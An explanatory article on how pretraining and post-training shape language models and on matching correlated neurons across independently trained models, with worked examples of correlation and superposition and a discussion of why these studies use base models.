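# Why feature comparisons use pretrained language models, and how instruction tuning and RLHF change internal features

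## What do pretraining and post-training do, and what is a feature?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers usually train it in two phases. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, which produces a pretrained or base model. Post-training then shapes how the model responds to people, which produces a chat model that many developers label "instruct".

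Researchers often compare the internals of two language models to find out whether models trained separately come to respond to the same things in text. Some of these comparisons include only base models. Whether that restriction matters depends on what each phase of training does and what inside a model can be compared.

### The stages of training

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to follow a model's training from start to finish. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the data for every stage. The table shows the stages that produced the institute's smaller chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, which has about seven billion parameters.

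| Stage | Data | What training pushes up | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | Probability of the next token | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected text, math and code problems, some instructions | The same | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | The same | 50 billion tokens |
| Instruction tuning (SFT) | Prompts with good responses | Probability of the response | 2.15 million prompts |
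| Preference training (DPO) | Prompts with a better and a worse response | The gap between the two | About 260,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning (RLVR) | Prompts with a way to score the answer | The score | About 172,000 prompts |

About three quarters of the pretraining text is web pages. At each position, the network predicts the next token, and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty, known as cross-entropy. This objective doesn't distinguish helpful answers from unhelpful ones, so the network learns to continue a rude forum thread as well as an encyclopedia article.

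Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), usually keeps pretraining's penalty but changes the text. The network trains on example instructions paired with good responses, and only the response tokens count toward the penalty. This is the setup in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which repeats the later training stages of a one-billion-parameter predecessor of Olmo 3.

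Preference training starts from judgments about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments, and the language model then trains to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It takes a chosen response c and a rejected response r, and minimizes

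loss = −log σ( β · [ (log π(c) − log π₀(c)) − (log π(r) − log π₀(r)) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from the start of the stage, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor. At the start, the term in brackets is zero, so the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the gap between the two responses widens, even if the chosen response doesn't become more probable.

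This difference from imitation affects benchmark results. When Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT on the chosen responses alone, a development model's benchmark average fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they used DPO to contrast those responses with ones from a much weaker model, the average rose to 72.9. They treated the larger model's response as the better one in each pair, without having a person compare the two.

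The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several responses to one prompt, and a program called a verifier checks each one, for instance by comparing its answer to an arithmetic problem with the known answer. Suppose one of four responses is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting their mean, 0.25, gives +0.75 for the right response and −0.25 for each of the others. Training then makes the right response more likely and the others less likely. Olmo 3 also includes open-ended chat prompts at this stage. Another language model scores the responses to those prompts, so their rewards are not strictly verifiable.

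RLHF and RLVR are both forms of reward optimization, and recipes for it differ in how strongly they keep a model close to its starting point. The replication in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* includes a small penalty for drifting from earlier predictions. Ettinger and colleagues dropped that penalty to allow freer updates.

### How much training is post-training?

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, or roughly one token for every 130 in pretraining. For SmolLM3, another openly documented model, it gives 37.5 billion unique tokens of post-training data and 8 trillion tokens in the first stage of pretraining, or about one for every 210.

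These ratios are rough because the model writes its own training text in reinforcement learning, so the number of tokens can't be inferred from the number of prompts. In the Olmo 3 models that reason at length before they answer, the average response in this stage ran to more than 10,000 tokens. Still, the developers estimate that the base model took over 90 percent of the total compute, which is broadly consistent with the token counts.

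A small amount of well-chosen data late in training can change a model's behavior a great deal. Midtraining adds less than 2 percent to the pretraining tokens, yet it raised the 7B base model's average on a group of math benchmarks from 23.5 to 59.8. Token counts don't measure how much the network changes internally, so they can't show that post-training leaves it nearly as it was.

The two phases also overlap. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training, so their base model had already been trained on the kind of text that post-training uses. Instruct's SFT started from a sister model, Olmo 3 Think, rather than from the base model. Olmo 3 Think had already gone through SFT on some 2.3 million examples with long written-out reasoning. "Base" and "chat" are the ends of a sequence of checkpoints, so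 comparing them measures all the changes made in between.

### One question, two formats

A base model given only the question "Which planet has the shortest year?" will continue it as some document might. It could add a second question like a quiz page, four options like an exam paper, or somebody's guess like a forum. To get an answer, the user has to supply the start of a document in which an answer comes next. Ettinger and colleagues used such a format to test base models on chat tasks. For this question, the prompt would be `Question: Which planet has the shortest year?`, then a line break and `Answer:`. "Mercury" is now a likely continuation, but the model is also likely to add another question after it, because nothing in the prompt marks the answer as the end of the text. The evaluators added stop tokens to cut the output off before it degenerated.

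A chat model receives the same question inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. One marker opens the user's turn, the question follows, and then come a marker that closes the turn and one that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there, perhaps with "Mercury has the shortest year, at about 88 Earth days", and then produces the marker that ends its own turn, at which point the software stops generating. The chat model still predicts one token at a time, but post-training has taught it what sort of text follows those markers.

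A base model may have seen little or no templated text. When the Olmo team ran reinforcement learning directly on their base model, simple prompts worked far better than the usual post-training templates. The team attributes this to the midtraining data, which left out most special formatting. For Instruct, they also added new tokens to the vocabulary to mark calls to outside tools. So anyone who wants to run a base model and a chat model on the same input must first choose between plain text, which is familiar to the base model, and templated text, which the chat model was built for.

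### Neurons and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at a given token position is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so the vector accumulates information. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

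A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position by itself. In the notation of Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, with h for the vector that enters the MLP, the computation is

m = φ(W_in h + b_in)

followed by the addition of W_out m + b_out to the residual stream. The matrix W_in and the offsets b_in hold learned weights, and φ is a simple function that lets positive numbers through and suppresses negative ones. The result m is the hidden layer of the MLP. Each of its coordinates is a neuron, and the value of that coordinate at a given token is the neuron's activation there.

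We can think of a neuron as a detector with an output. Its row of W_in determines which pattern in h activates it, and its column of W_out determines what it adds to the residual stream when active. The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons in this sense. The language models that Dravid and colleagues studied have between about 40 thousand and 2 million neurons each.

### Features and superposition

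A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as the text being JavaScript or the current word naming a city. Features would be easiest to study if each had its own neuron, and occasionally one nearly does. Dravid and colleagues used the activations of a single neuron in Pythia-6.9B, an openly released base model, to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages, with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. A neuron like that is called monosemantic because it responds to one coherent thing. Another neuron in the same model also fires on JavaScript but scored only 0.09, and the examples that activate it include web code in general and related languages.

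Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and people's names, depending on context.

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Let J be the strength of the feature "JavaScript" and C the strength of "city name", each between 0 and 1, and suppose a neuron's activation is 0.8·J + 0.6·C. A plain JavaScript program gives 0.8, a sentence about Lisbon gives 0.6, and a JavaScript program that lists cities gives 1.4. But an activation of 0.6 could mean C = 1 and J = 0, or J = 0.75 and C = 0, and we can't determine which from this neuron alone.

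If a second neuron's activation is 0.6·J − 0.8·C (ignoring φ), then adding 0.8 times the first neuron's activation to 0.6 times the second's gives exactly J. The network therefore represents JavaScript along a direction that spans both neurons. Neither neuron responds to only one feature, because the feature directions learned in training don't line up with the axes of the individual neurons.

That example had as many neurons as features. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has neurons, so some mixing is unavoidable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the superposition hypothesis as the idea that features are encoded along almost orthogonal directions, meaning nearly at right angles to each other.

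A network can store three features in two neurons by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the features exactly. When the first two are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength. The scheme works as long as features are rarely active together. Most features of language meet this condition (few sentences concern both JavaScript and Lisbon), so a network can gain more from storing extra features than it loses to occasional interference.

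*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons, but notes that superposition may cause some instances of them. Much of the evidence comes from very small networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues found both clean and polysemantic neurons in the same layer of such a network, as researchers had observed in real ones. They expected superposition to carry over to large models, but were much less sure that its neat geometry would.

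Comparing two models neuron by neuron is difficult because each may mix its features differently. One network might have a neuron that responds to both JavaScript and cities, while another has one that responds to both JavaScript and dates. Both networks represent JavaScript, but these neurons will agree only in part. Two tools try to recover the features themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one feature. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two or more models at once, to show which features they share and which belong to only one of them.

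Post-training could in principle disturb any of this by creating features, removing them, moving them to other directions, or leaving them in place but changing when they become active. Dravid and colleagues compared language models without post-training and suggested studying its effect on shared neurons in future work. The questions to answer are therefore why some comparisons leave out chat models and what post-training changes inside a model.

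## How are neurons matched between independently trained models?

Neuron 500 in one language model has no particular relation to neuron 500 in another. Training starts from random weights, and the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two of them along with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Researchers therefore match neurons by running both models on the same text and looking for pairs whose activations rise and fall together.

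The name "Rosetta Neurons" for such pairs comes from computer vision. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared eight vision models that differed in architecture and training task, and found units in different models that respond to the same object parts, contours and colors. A typical comparison found around 50 shared concepts. Three of its four authors later adapted the method to language models in the 2026 study by Dravid and colleagues.

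### From text to correlations

Dravid and colleagues ran both models on the same text, about 10 million tokens, and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at every token. They drew the sequences at random from The Pile, an open collection of web pages, books, scientific papers, code and other writing.

The two records don't line up at first, because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose model A splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", while model B splits it into "unbel", "iev" and "able". The procedure finds the byte position of each token boundary in the text and keeps only the boundaries that both models share. The only shared boundary inside this word is just before "able", so the spans are "unbeliev" and "able". If a neuron in model A activates at 0.2 on "un" and 1.0 on "believ", its value for the first span is the mean, 0.6. Every neuron in either model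 now has one value per span, although averaging blurs the activation of any neuron that responds to only one piece of a word.

The similarity of a neuron u in model A and a neuron v in model B is the Pearson correlation of their values:

sim(u, v) = (1/N) · Σₜ [ (uₜ − μᵤ) / σᵤ ] · [ (vₜ − μᵥ) / σᵥ ]

Here uₜ and vₜ are the two neurons' values at aligned position t, N is the number of positions, and μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation over all positions. The correlation is 1 for a perfect positive linear relation, 0 for no linear relation, and −1 for a perfect negative one. It ignores differences in scale and offset, which is useful because two models may use different ranges of numbers for the same feature. For example, a neuron with the values 0, 0, 4, 0 and another with the values 1, 1, 3, 1 have a correlation of exactly 1.

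A neuron that detects JavaScript barely activates on most text, so its correlations depend on the few positions where it fires, and a small sample may contain none. Dravid and colleagues tried samples of a thousand to 100 million tokens on one pair of models, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B. The set of matched neurons became steadily more stable as the sample grew, and they chose 10 million tokens as a compromise between stability and computation.

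The procedure takes a lot of compute because it compares every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other, regardless of layer. Two small models with 40 thousand neurons each give 1.6 billion correlations. Matching two models of that size took eight GPUs about half an hour, and matching two models of around 30 billion parameters took about a day.

### Mutual best matches

The procedure keeps a pair of neurons if each is the other's best match. In a table of correlations, the entry for the pair must be the largest in its row and also the largest in its column. Here is an invented example with three neurons per model:

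| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

A1 and B1 match because each correlates most strongly with the other, at 0.82. A2 also correlates most strongly with B1, at 0.64, but B1 correlates more strongly with A1, so A2 has no match. B2 has no match either, because it correlates most strongly with A2, which correlates more strongly with B1. A3 and B3 match with a correlation of only 0.22, because neither has a higher correlation with any other neuron in the opposite model.

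Requiring the match in both directions removes one-sided pairs, such as when one broadly active neuron is the nearest neighbor of many others. It can also remove genuine counterparts, for example if A2 is a near duplicate of A1 that responds to the same feature. *Rosetta Neurons* allowed for duplicates by accepting pairs in which each unit was among the other's five nearest neighbors, then grouping units that matched each other within a single model. The later study accepts only the single nearest neighbor by default, so extra duplicates count as unmatched.

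If we instead let each neuron in the table have two nearest neighbors, five of the nine pairs qualify. Dravid and colleagues tested similarly loose rules and found more pairs, but the count grew with model size at about the same rate as under the stricter rule.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random seed. They correlated neurons across the models over 100 million tokens from The Pile. This is the most favorable case for finding matches, since models that differ in more than the seed would presumably have less in common.

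They instead found each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models, and averaged the four numbers. They then subtracted a baseline, computed the same way after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of those neurons. If a random mixture correlates with the original neuron just as well, the match is not evidence that individual neurons correspond. They classed a neuron as universal if the difference, its excess correlation, was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled.

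By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3 percent) were universal. The share was 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small.

We can't compare these percentages directly with counts of mutual best matches, because the two rules select different neurons. Suppose the baseline in the example above is 0.10 for every neuron. The excess correlations of A1, A2 and A3 are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.12, so the threshold picks A1 and A2, whereas the mutual rule picks A1 and A3. The threshold excludes weak matches like A3's but allows several neurons to share the same best match, which the mutual rule doesn't.

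The universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found were mostly easy to interpret. The most common type fires on a particular word or part of a word, often with several near duplicates. Eighteen of the 26 letters of the alphabet have a neuron that fires on that letter and more weakly on tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to the previous token, to position in the text, to grammatical features such as negation, or to topics such as medicine. Universal neurons also tended to be inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as we would expect of a detector for a single feature. The activity of the remaining neurons usually followed a rough bell curve.

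Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used the same kind of measure to study when these neurons appear. They examined five GPT-2 small models on 5 million tokens, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the share of neurons that were universal was 4.74, 5.56 and 5.71 percent. The first figure is more than four fifths of the last, so most of the rise must have happened before the first checkpoint, in the first quarter of training. Over 80 percent of universal neurons were still universal at the later checkpoints, and more than 90 percent in layers 10 and 11, near the end of the network.

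The percentage depends heavily on the threshold. At three quarters of training, it is 11.33 percent with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41 percent with a threshold of 0.6. The upward trend holds at all three thresholds, so it's more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Nandan and colleagues also set neurons to zero and measured how the models' predictions changed. Zeroing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, with the largest effect in the first layer, while zeroing all the others made little difference. That small effect is surprising because the other neurons are about 95 percent of the total, so the finding needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

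### More matches, but a smaller share

Gurnee and colleagues wondered whether larger models have proportionally fewer universal neurons, but their data was inconclusive. GPT-2 medium had a lower share than GPT-2 small, but so did Pythia-160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small.

The comparisons by Dravid and colleagues cover a much wider range. They used four families of base models, Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5, from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They paired models of similar size from different families, counted the mutual best matches, and repeated this at larger and larger sizes. The counts fit a power law,

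number of matches = c · x^α

where x is the average number of neurons in the two models and c is a constant that depends on the families. The exponent α came out between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination of families. The fits look excellent, with R² around 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit), though each curve has only three to six points, and a smooth increase over so few points will often look like a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

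An exponent in this range means that doubling the number of neurons multiplies the number of matches by 1.4 to 1.6. The largest models have about 50 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number of matches would grow between 7 and 15 times over that range, and the share of neurons that match would fall to between a seventh and a third of its starting value. This agrees with the guess that the share declines with size, although the definition of a match has changed.

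The pattern also held when the researchers counted only neurons that matched in two other families at once. Vision models had exponents in the same range, except for the DINOv3 family.

A count of mutual best matches means little without a control, because the largest entry in any table is always a match. In an n by n table of unrelated random numbers, each entry has a probability of 1/(2n − 1) of being the largest in both its row and its column, so noise alone would produce about n/2 matches. A higher count could therefore reflect only a larger table.

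Dravid and colleagues ran two controls. They first applied the procedure to untrained networks with random weights and found few matches and no systematic growth with size. They then took the trained models but shuffled the text positions for one model in each pair, so that the correlations compared activations at unrelated positions. Shuffling preserves how often and how strongly each neuron fires, but the number of matches dropped to between roughly 20 and 100, with no clear trend. These counts are far below n/2, so the entries in a real shuffled table can't be independent, plausibly because a few neurons with rare, very large activations are the best partner of many others. Whatever the reason, the growth in the real counts depends on the two models responding to the same text.

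The matched neurons are also more selective in larger models. To measure this, the researchers compared what each neuron adds to the residual stream with the direction for each token in the vocabulary. Some neurons strongly affect a few tokens and barely affect the rest, while others slightly affect all of them. Excess kurtosis distinguishes the two kinds because it is high when a few values are extreme and near zero for a bell curve. Its average rose with model size among the Rosetta Neurons of Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, and stayed near zero among the other neurons. The statistic is calculated from the weights, so it doesn't simply remeasure the activations used for matching.

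Among the 20 passages that most activate each matched neuron, larger models had more code and mathematics, relative to how common such text is in The Pile, and less general prose or conversation. All the Pythia models trained on the same data for the same number of tokens, so more exposure to code can't explain the shift. Random samples of unmatched neurons didn't show this shift.

The most concrete example is a matched JavaScript neuron in Pythia-6.9B. The researchers chose it by its behavior on The Pile, before they turned to a separate collection of labeled code. They then trained the largest GPT-2 model further on the functions that activated this neuron most. The model's perplexity on unseen JavaScript, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, fell to 3.02, compared with 3.01 after training on correctly labeled JavaScript and 3.59 after training on randomly selected code.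 The neuron was almost as useful as the labels for selecting training data, but it was a single hand-picked example, and the average Rosetta Neuron may respond much less selectively.

### Why some neurons recur

Dravid and colleagues explain these results through superposition. A neuron that mostly represents one widely useful feature should have a counterpart in another model, while one that heavily mixes features probably won't. Their isolation score, s, is the neuron's variance from one feature divided by its variance from everything else, so a higher score means less mixing.

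The link to correlation takes only a few lines. Let z be the strength of the feature, scaled to have a variance of 1. Divide the neuron's activation by its weight on the feature, which doesn't affect any correlation, and leave out constant offsets. The neuron in model A is then

y = z + e

where e contains the other features and noise. Since z has a variance of 1, e has a variance of 1/s. The counterpart in model B is y′ = z + e′, and in the simplest case it has the same isolation score. If e and e′ are unrelated to z and to each other, the two neurons have only z in common, so

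Cov(y, y′) = Var(z) = 1

Var(y) = Var(y′) = 1 + 1/s

correlation = 1 / (1 + 1/s) = s / (1 + s)

When a feature accounts for half of each neuron's variance, s = 1 and the neurons correlate at 0.5. The correlation is 0.8 when s = 4 and 0.9 when s = 9. If the two neurons have different values of s, their correlation is the geometric mean of the correlations for those two values. For example, a clean neuron with s = 9 and a mixed one with s = 1 correlate at about 0.67, the geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.5.

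We can check the formula on the earlier example of a neuron with activation 0.8·J + 0.6·C, where J stands for JavaScript and C for city names. Suppose a second model has a neuron with activation 0.8·J + 0.6·D, where D stands for dates, and suppose the three features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. JavaScript contributes 0.64 of each neuron's variance and the other feature contributes 0.36, so s is 0.64/0.36, or about 1.78, and the correlation is 0.64.

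The derivation depends on the leftovers being unrelated across models. They should be unrelated because a network can pack its less important features together in a huge number of roughly equivalent ways, and two separate training runs are unlikely to arrive at the same one. If we treat each model's mixture as a random direction in a high-dimensional space, the covariance of the leftovers is zero on average, and its typical size shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

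The second part of the account concerns which features become isolated. Rank the features by importance, meaning how much each helps to reduce the model's loss, and let the importance of the feature at rank r be proportional to r^(−β) with β above 1. Dravid and colleagues then treat training as if it solved an allocation problem over N neurons:

maximize Σ wᵣ · log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

Here wᵣ is the importance of feature r, sᵣ is its isolation score in the neuron that represents it most cleanly, and κ is a constant. The logarithm expresses diminishing returns. Raising sᵣ from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to a feature's term, before weighting by importance, but raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.10. The limit comes from assuming that total activation variance grows in proportion to the number of neurons, which restricts how much clean signal can be distributed.

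At the optimum, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that has any. This makes 1 + sᵣ proportional to importance, and the solution is

sᵣ = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

down to a cutoff rank r₀, beyond which no feature has a neuron that isolates it. With β = 2 and r₀ = 100, the feature at rank 10 has a score of 99, the one at rank 50 has 3, and the one at rank 80 has 0.56. If a match requires a score of at least 3, the top 50 features have Rosetta Neurons.

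If the network is four times as large and β = 2, the cutoff roughly doubles to 200. The top 100 features now qualify, twice as many as before. The score at rank 10 rises from 99 to 399, so features that were already clean become cleaner. In general, the number of matches grows as N^(1/β), which is always slower than N.

The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of β between 2 and about 1.4. But Dravid and colleagues didn't measure β separately in these models, and a suitable β can produce any exponent below 1, so the growth curves alone are weak evidence for the account. The rising selectivity is a better test because the account predicts it for any β above 1. In a simulation they ran, the matching procedure also closely recovered the predicted growth. They had built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons, so the simulation shows that the matching step works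 as predicted, but not that training real networks produces those scores.

A clean neuron in one model has a counterpart in another only if the other model isolates the same feature. To ensure this, the theory also assumes that both models were trained on comparable data, so that features rank in roughly the same order in both. This is only approximately true of actual pairs. GPT-2 was trained on little code, so JavaScript should rank lower in it than in Pythia. A JavaScript neuron in Pythia could easily have a counterpart in OPT but not in GPT-2.

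### What a match can miss

In the theory, a match requires an isolation score above 1 in both models, which implies a correlation above 0.5. The procedure used in practice has no such minimum, so A3 and B3 could match at a correlation of 0.22. The shuffling control makes it unlikely that many of these weak matches are due to chance. They may still be only partial counterparts, for instance if one neuron responds to code in general and the other to curly brackets. Finding strict counterparts would also require a minimum correlation.

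A high correlation doesn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic either. If both models had a neuron with activation 0.8·J + 0.6·C, the two neurons would correlate perfectly even though each mixes two features. Such coincidences are unlikely under the theory, but some features may be natural to combine, and models trained on similar data might combine them in similar ways.

A neuron's activations also don't determine its effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues studied output weights separately and found neurons in the later layers that raise the probability of a set of related tokens, such as years, and others that lower it. The suppressing neurons fire far more often when the next token is in the set they suppress. So a neuron that promotes years and one that suppresses them could fire in many of the same places, and matching by activations could pair them despite their opposite effects.

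Matching individual neurons probably fails most often on features that a model spreads over many neurons. Suppose model A has a neuron that responds only to JavaScript, while model B spreads the same feature evenly over 100 neurons, so that the feature accounts for 1 percent of each neuron's variance. Each of those neurons then has a correlation of only 0.1 with the one in model A. A weighted sum of all 100 might recover the feature almost exactly, but the procedure compares only single neurons. Gurnee and colleagues took their low percentages as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. Dravid and colleagues similarly caution that Rosetta Neurons don't map all the computation that models share.

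Some direct evidence suggests that models have more in common than is found by training autoencoders separately and then matching their features. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with a single dictionary for four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. It explained 96.6 percent as much of the variance in the models' activations as separate autoencoders did. The activations of its dictionary entries correlated across models 1.8 times as highly as those of entries paired up from separate autoencoders after training.

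Some of that advantage may come from the training itself, which rewards dictionary entries for reconstructing other models' activations as well as those of their own model. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that this could directly produce some of the agreement they measured. Still, a shared dictionary could hardly have reconstructed all four models' activations so well if the models had few features in common, so a low count of matched neurons doesn't show that the models share little structure.

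## Why are post-trained models left out of the matching?

In one sentence of an appendix, Dravid and colleagues limit the language models to pretrained ones that haven't undergone post-training, but they give no reason there. In the closing discussion, they list the effect of post-training on universal neurons as a question for future work, alongside how such neurons emerge during training. They don't claim that matching would fail on chat models.

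The researchers also exclude post-trained models only in the language half of the study. In the vision half, they matched neurons from Sana, a family of image generators made by distillation, which trains a network to reproduce another network's outputs. Distillation is arguably a kind of post-training.

Their reasons therefore have to be inferred, and the ones suggested below are based on the method, its assumptions, and what other researchers report about comparing base and chat models.

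### What other comparisons include

In recent comparisons, researchers have mostly used pretrained models and said little about why. In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2026) compared 43 models from 10 families by the linguistic properties that organize their representations of sentences. Where developers name the versions differently, as with Qwen3 and Ministral 3, they list the one labeled "Base". They don't discuss chat versions. The closest they come to giving a reason is noting that all 43 models share the objective of predicting the next token, which wouldn't hold for models with preference training or reinforcement learning.

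Ognev and colleagues also trained their shared dictionary on four base models. They then froze it and attached other models, including post-trained ones, by training only a new encoder, decoder and offsets for each. The post-trained models were therefore fitted to features learned from base models.

By contrast, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) analyzes convergence using only the 14 instruction-tuned models among the 18 it covers. The other four are three base models and one that has had instruction tuning but no preference training.

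Some studies mix base and post-trained models. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of behavior rather than internals, tests 41 models from five families and includes both base and chat versions of four of them. In other cases, the reader can't tell which kind a study used. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models and described the two GPT-2 models as lacking modern instruction tuning. They listed the recent models only by short names such as Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which suggest base models but don't confirm it, and planned to release the exact identifiers with their code.

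It makes sense to hold post-training fixed in any of these designs. The simplest way is to use only base models, because developers mean roughly the same thing by "no post-training" but can mean very different things by "instruction-tuned."

### Would chat models still rank features alike?

The theory behind Rosetta Neurons assumes that features have roughly the same order of importance in two models. Dravid and colleagues take importance to reflect how common, predictive, and relevant to the task a feature is.

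Post-training could change how features rank in importance, because each developer adds different data and the loss itself changes. For example, a feature that indicates a request for something dangerous does little to predict ordinary web pages, but it is very useful to a model being trained to refuse such requests. If one developer trains heavily on refusals and another on mathematics, the most important features may no longer be the same in both models.

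In the earlier example of the allocation formula, β is 2, the cutoff rank is 100, and the feature at rank 80 has an isolation score of 0.56. Under the theory, a feature's best neurons match only if its score exceeds 1 in both models. If the feature is at rank 80 in both, those neurons correlate at only 0.36 and don't match. If post-training lifts the feature to rank 40 in one model, its score there rises to 5.25 and the correlation rises to 0.55, but the neurons still don't match because the score in the other model is still 0.56. If both developers lift the feature to rank 40, the correlation is 0.84 and the neurons match.

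Post-training can also break an existing match. Suppose a feature starts at rank 40 in both models, with a correlation of 0.84. If post-training moves it to rank 80 in one model, the correlation falls to 0.55 and the match is lost. So in this theory, post-training removes matches when it changes two models in different ways, but may preserve matches or create new ones when it changes them in the same way.

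The effect may not be large, for two reasons. First, the formula describes a network that has reached the best allocation for its loss, and post-training, which is much shorter than pretraining, may not reach it. Second, the base models in the study already differ in their training data. GPT-2 saw little code, yet comparisons with it still follow a power law, so the method evidently works even when models differ somewhat in which features matter. We don't know whether post-training creates differences too large for the method to work.

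### What added activity does to a correlation

The theory above concerns which features a model isolates, but post-training could also leave a neuron's main feature unchanged and add something else to its activity. Whether this makes two neurons less alike depends on what it adds.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Take a pair of neurons with an isolation score of 4, which correlate at 0.80. In the units of the earlier derivation, the shared feature contributes a variance of 1 and everything else contributes 0.25, for a total of 1.25 per neuron. Suppose post-training adds activity worth 25 percent of that total, or 0.3125, which brings each neuron's variance to 1.5625. If the additions are unrelated, the neurons still have only the original feature in common, and

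correlation = 1 / 1.5625 = 0.64

If the same component is added to both neurons, perhaps because both now also respond to polite requests, then the shared part grows as well:

correlation = (1 + 0.3125) / 1.5625 = 0.84

More generally, let ρ be the original correlation, a the added variance as a fraction of the original total, and q the correlation between the two additions. If the additions are unrelated to everything the neurons did before, then

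new correlation = (ρ + a·q) / (1 + a)

The table gives some cases for ρ = 0.80 and a = 0.25.

| What post-training adds | New correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 |
| Unrelated activity in one model only | 0.72 |
| Unrelated activity in both models | 0.64 |
| Additions that correlate at 0.5 | 0.74 |
| The same activity in both models | 0.84 |

The correlation falls unless the additions are at least as similar to each other as the neurons already were (q ≥ ρ). This condition is hard to meet for a pair at 0.80 but easy for one at 0.30, so similar post-training could strengthen weak matches while it weakens strong ones.

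Lower correlations don't necessarily reduce the number of matches, because the procedure doesn't require a minimum correlation. If post-training adds unrelated variance equal to 25 percent of each neuron's original variance in both models, every correlation in the table falls to four fifths of its former value. Their ranking stays the same, so the matches do too, given enough text to estimate the correlations accurately.

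The matches change only if post-training affects some neurons more than others. In the earlier three-by-three example, A1 matched B1 because their correlation was 0.82, while A2's correlation with B1 was 0.64. Suppose post-training adds enough unrelated activity to A1 to halve all its correlations. Its correlation with B1 falls to 0.41, so B1 now matches A2. There are still two matches, but they don't involve the same neurons. A study of chat models could therefore find as many matches as a study of base models, but among partly different neurons.

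The correlation can go up or down, and the count can stay the same in either case. Leaving out chat models removes this unknown from the comparison, rather than avoiding a known loss of matches.

### Recipe and size

A scaling curve is easiest to interpret when its models differ in little besides size. The Pythia models come close to this, but a family of chat models may not. A developer might train its larger models with more reinforcement learning, or with preference data from a different source, without disclosing either choice.

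Even modest differences of this kind would change the measured exponent. Suppose the true number of matches grows as the number of neurons to the power 0.6, so that 50 times as many neurons give 10.5 times as many matches. If post-training removes a fifth of the largest models' matches and doesn't affect the smallest models, the growth factor falls to 8.4, and the exponent calculated from the two ends of the curve is 0.54. If it instead gives the largest models a fifth more matches, the exponent is 0.65. The gap between those two values is about half the width of the range that Dravid and colleagues observed across all their model families, 0.5 to 0.7. The effect of size couldn't be separated from the effect of post-training by looking at such a curve.

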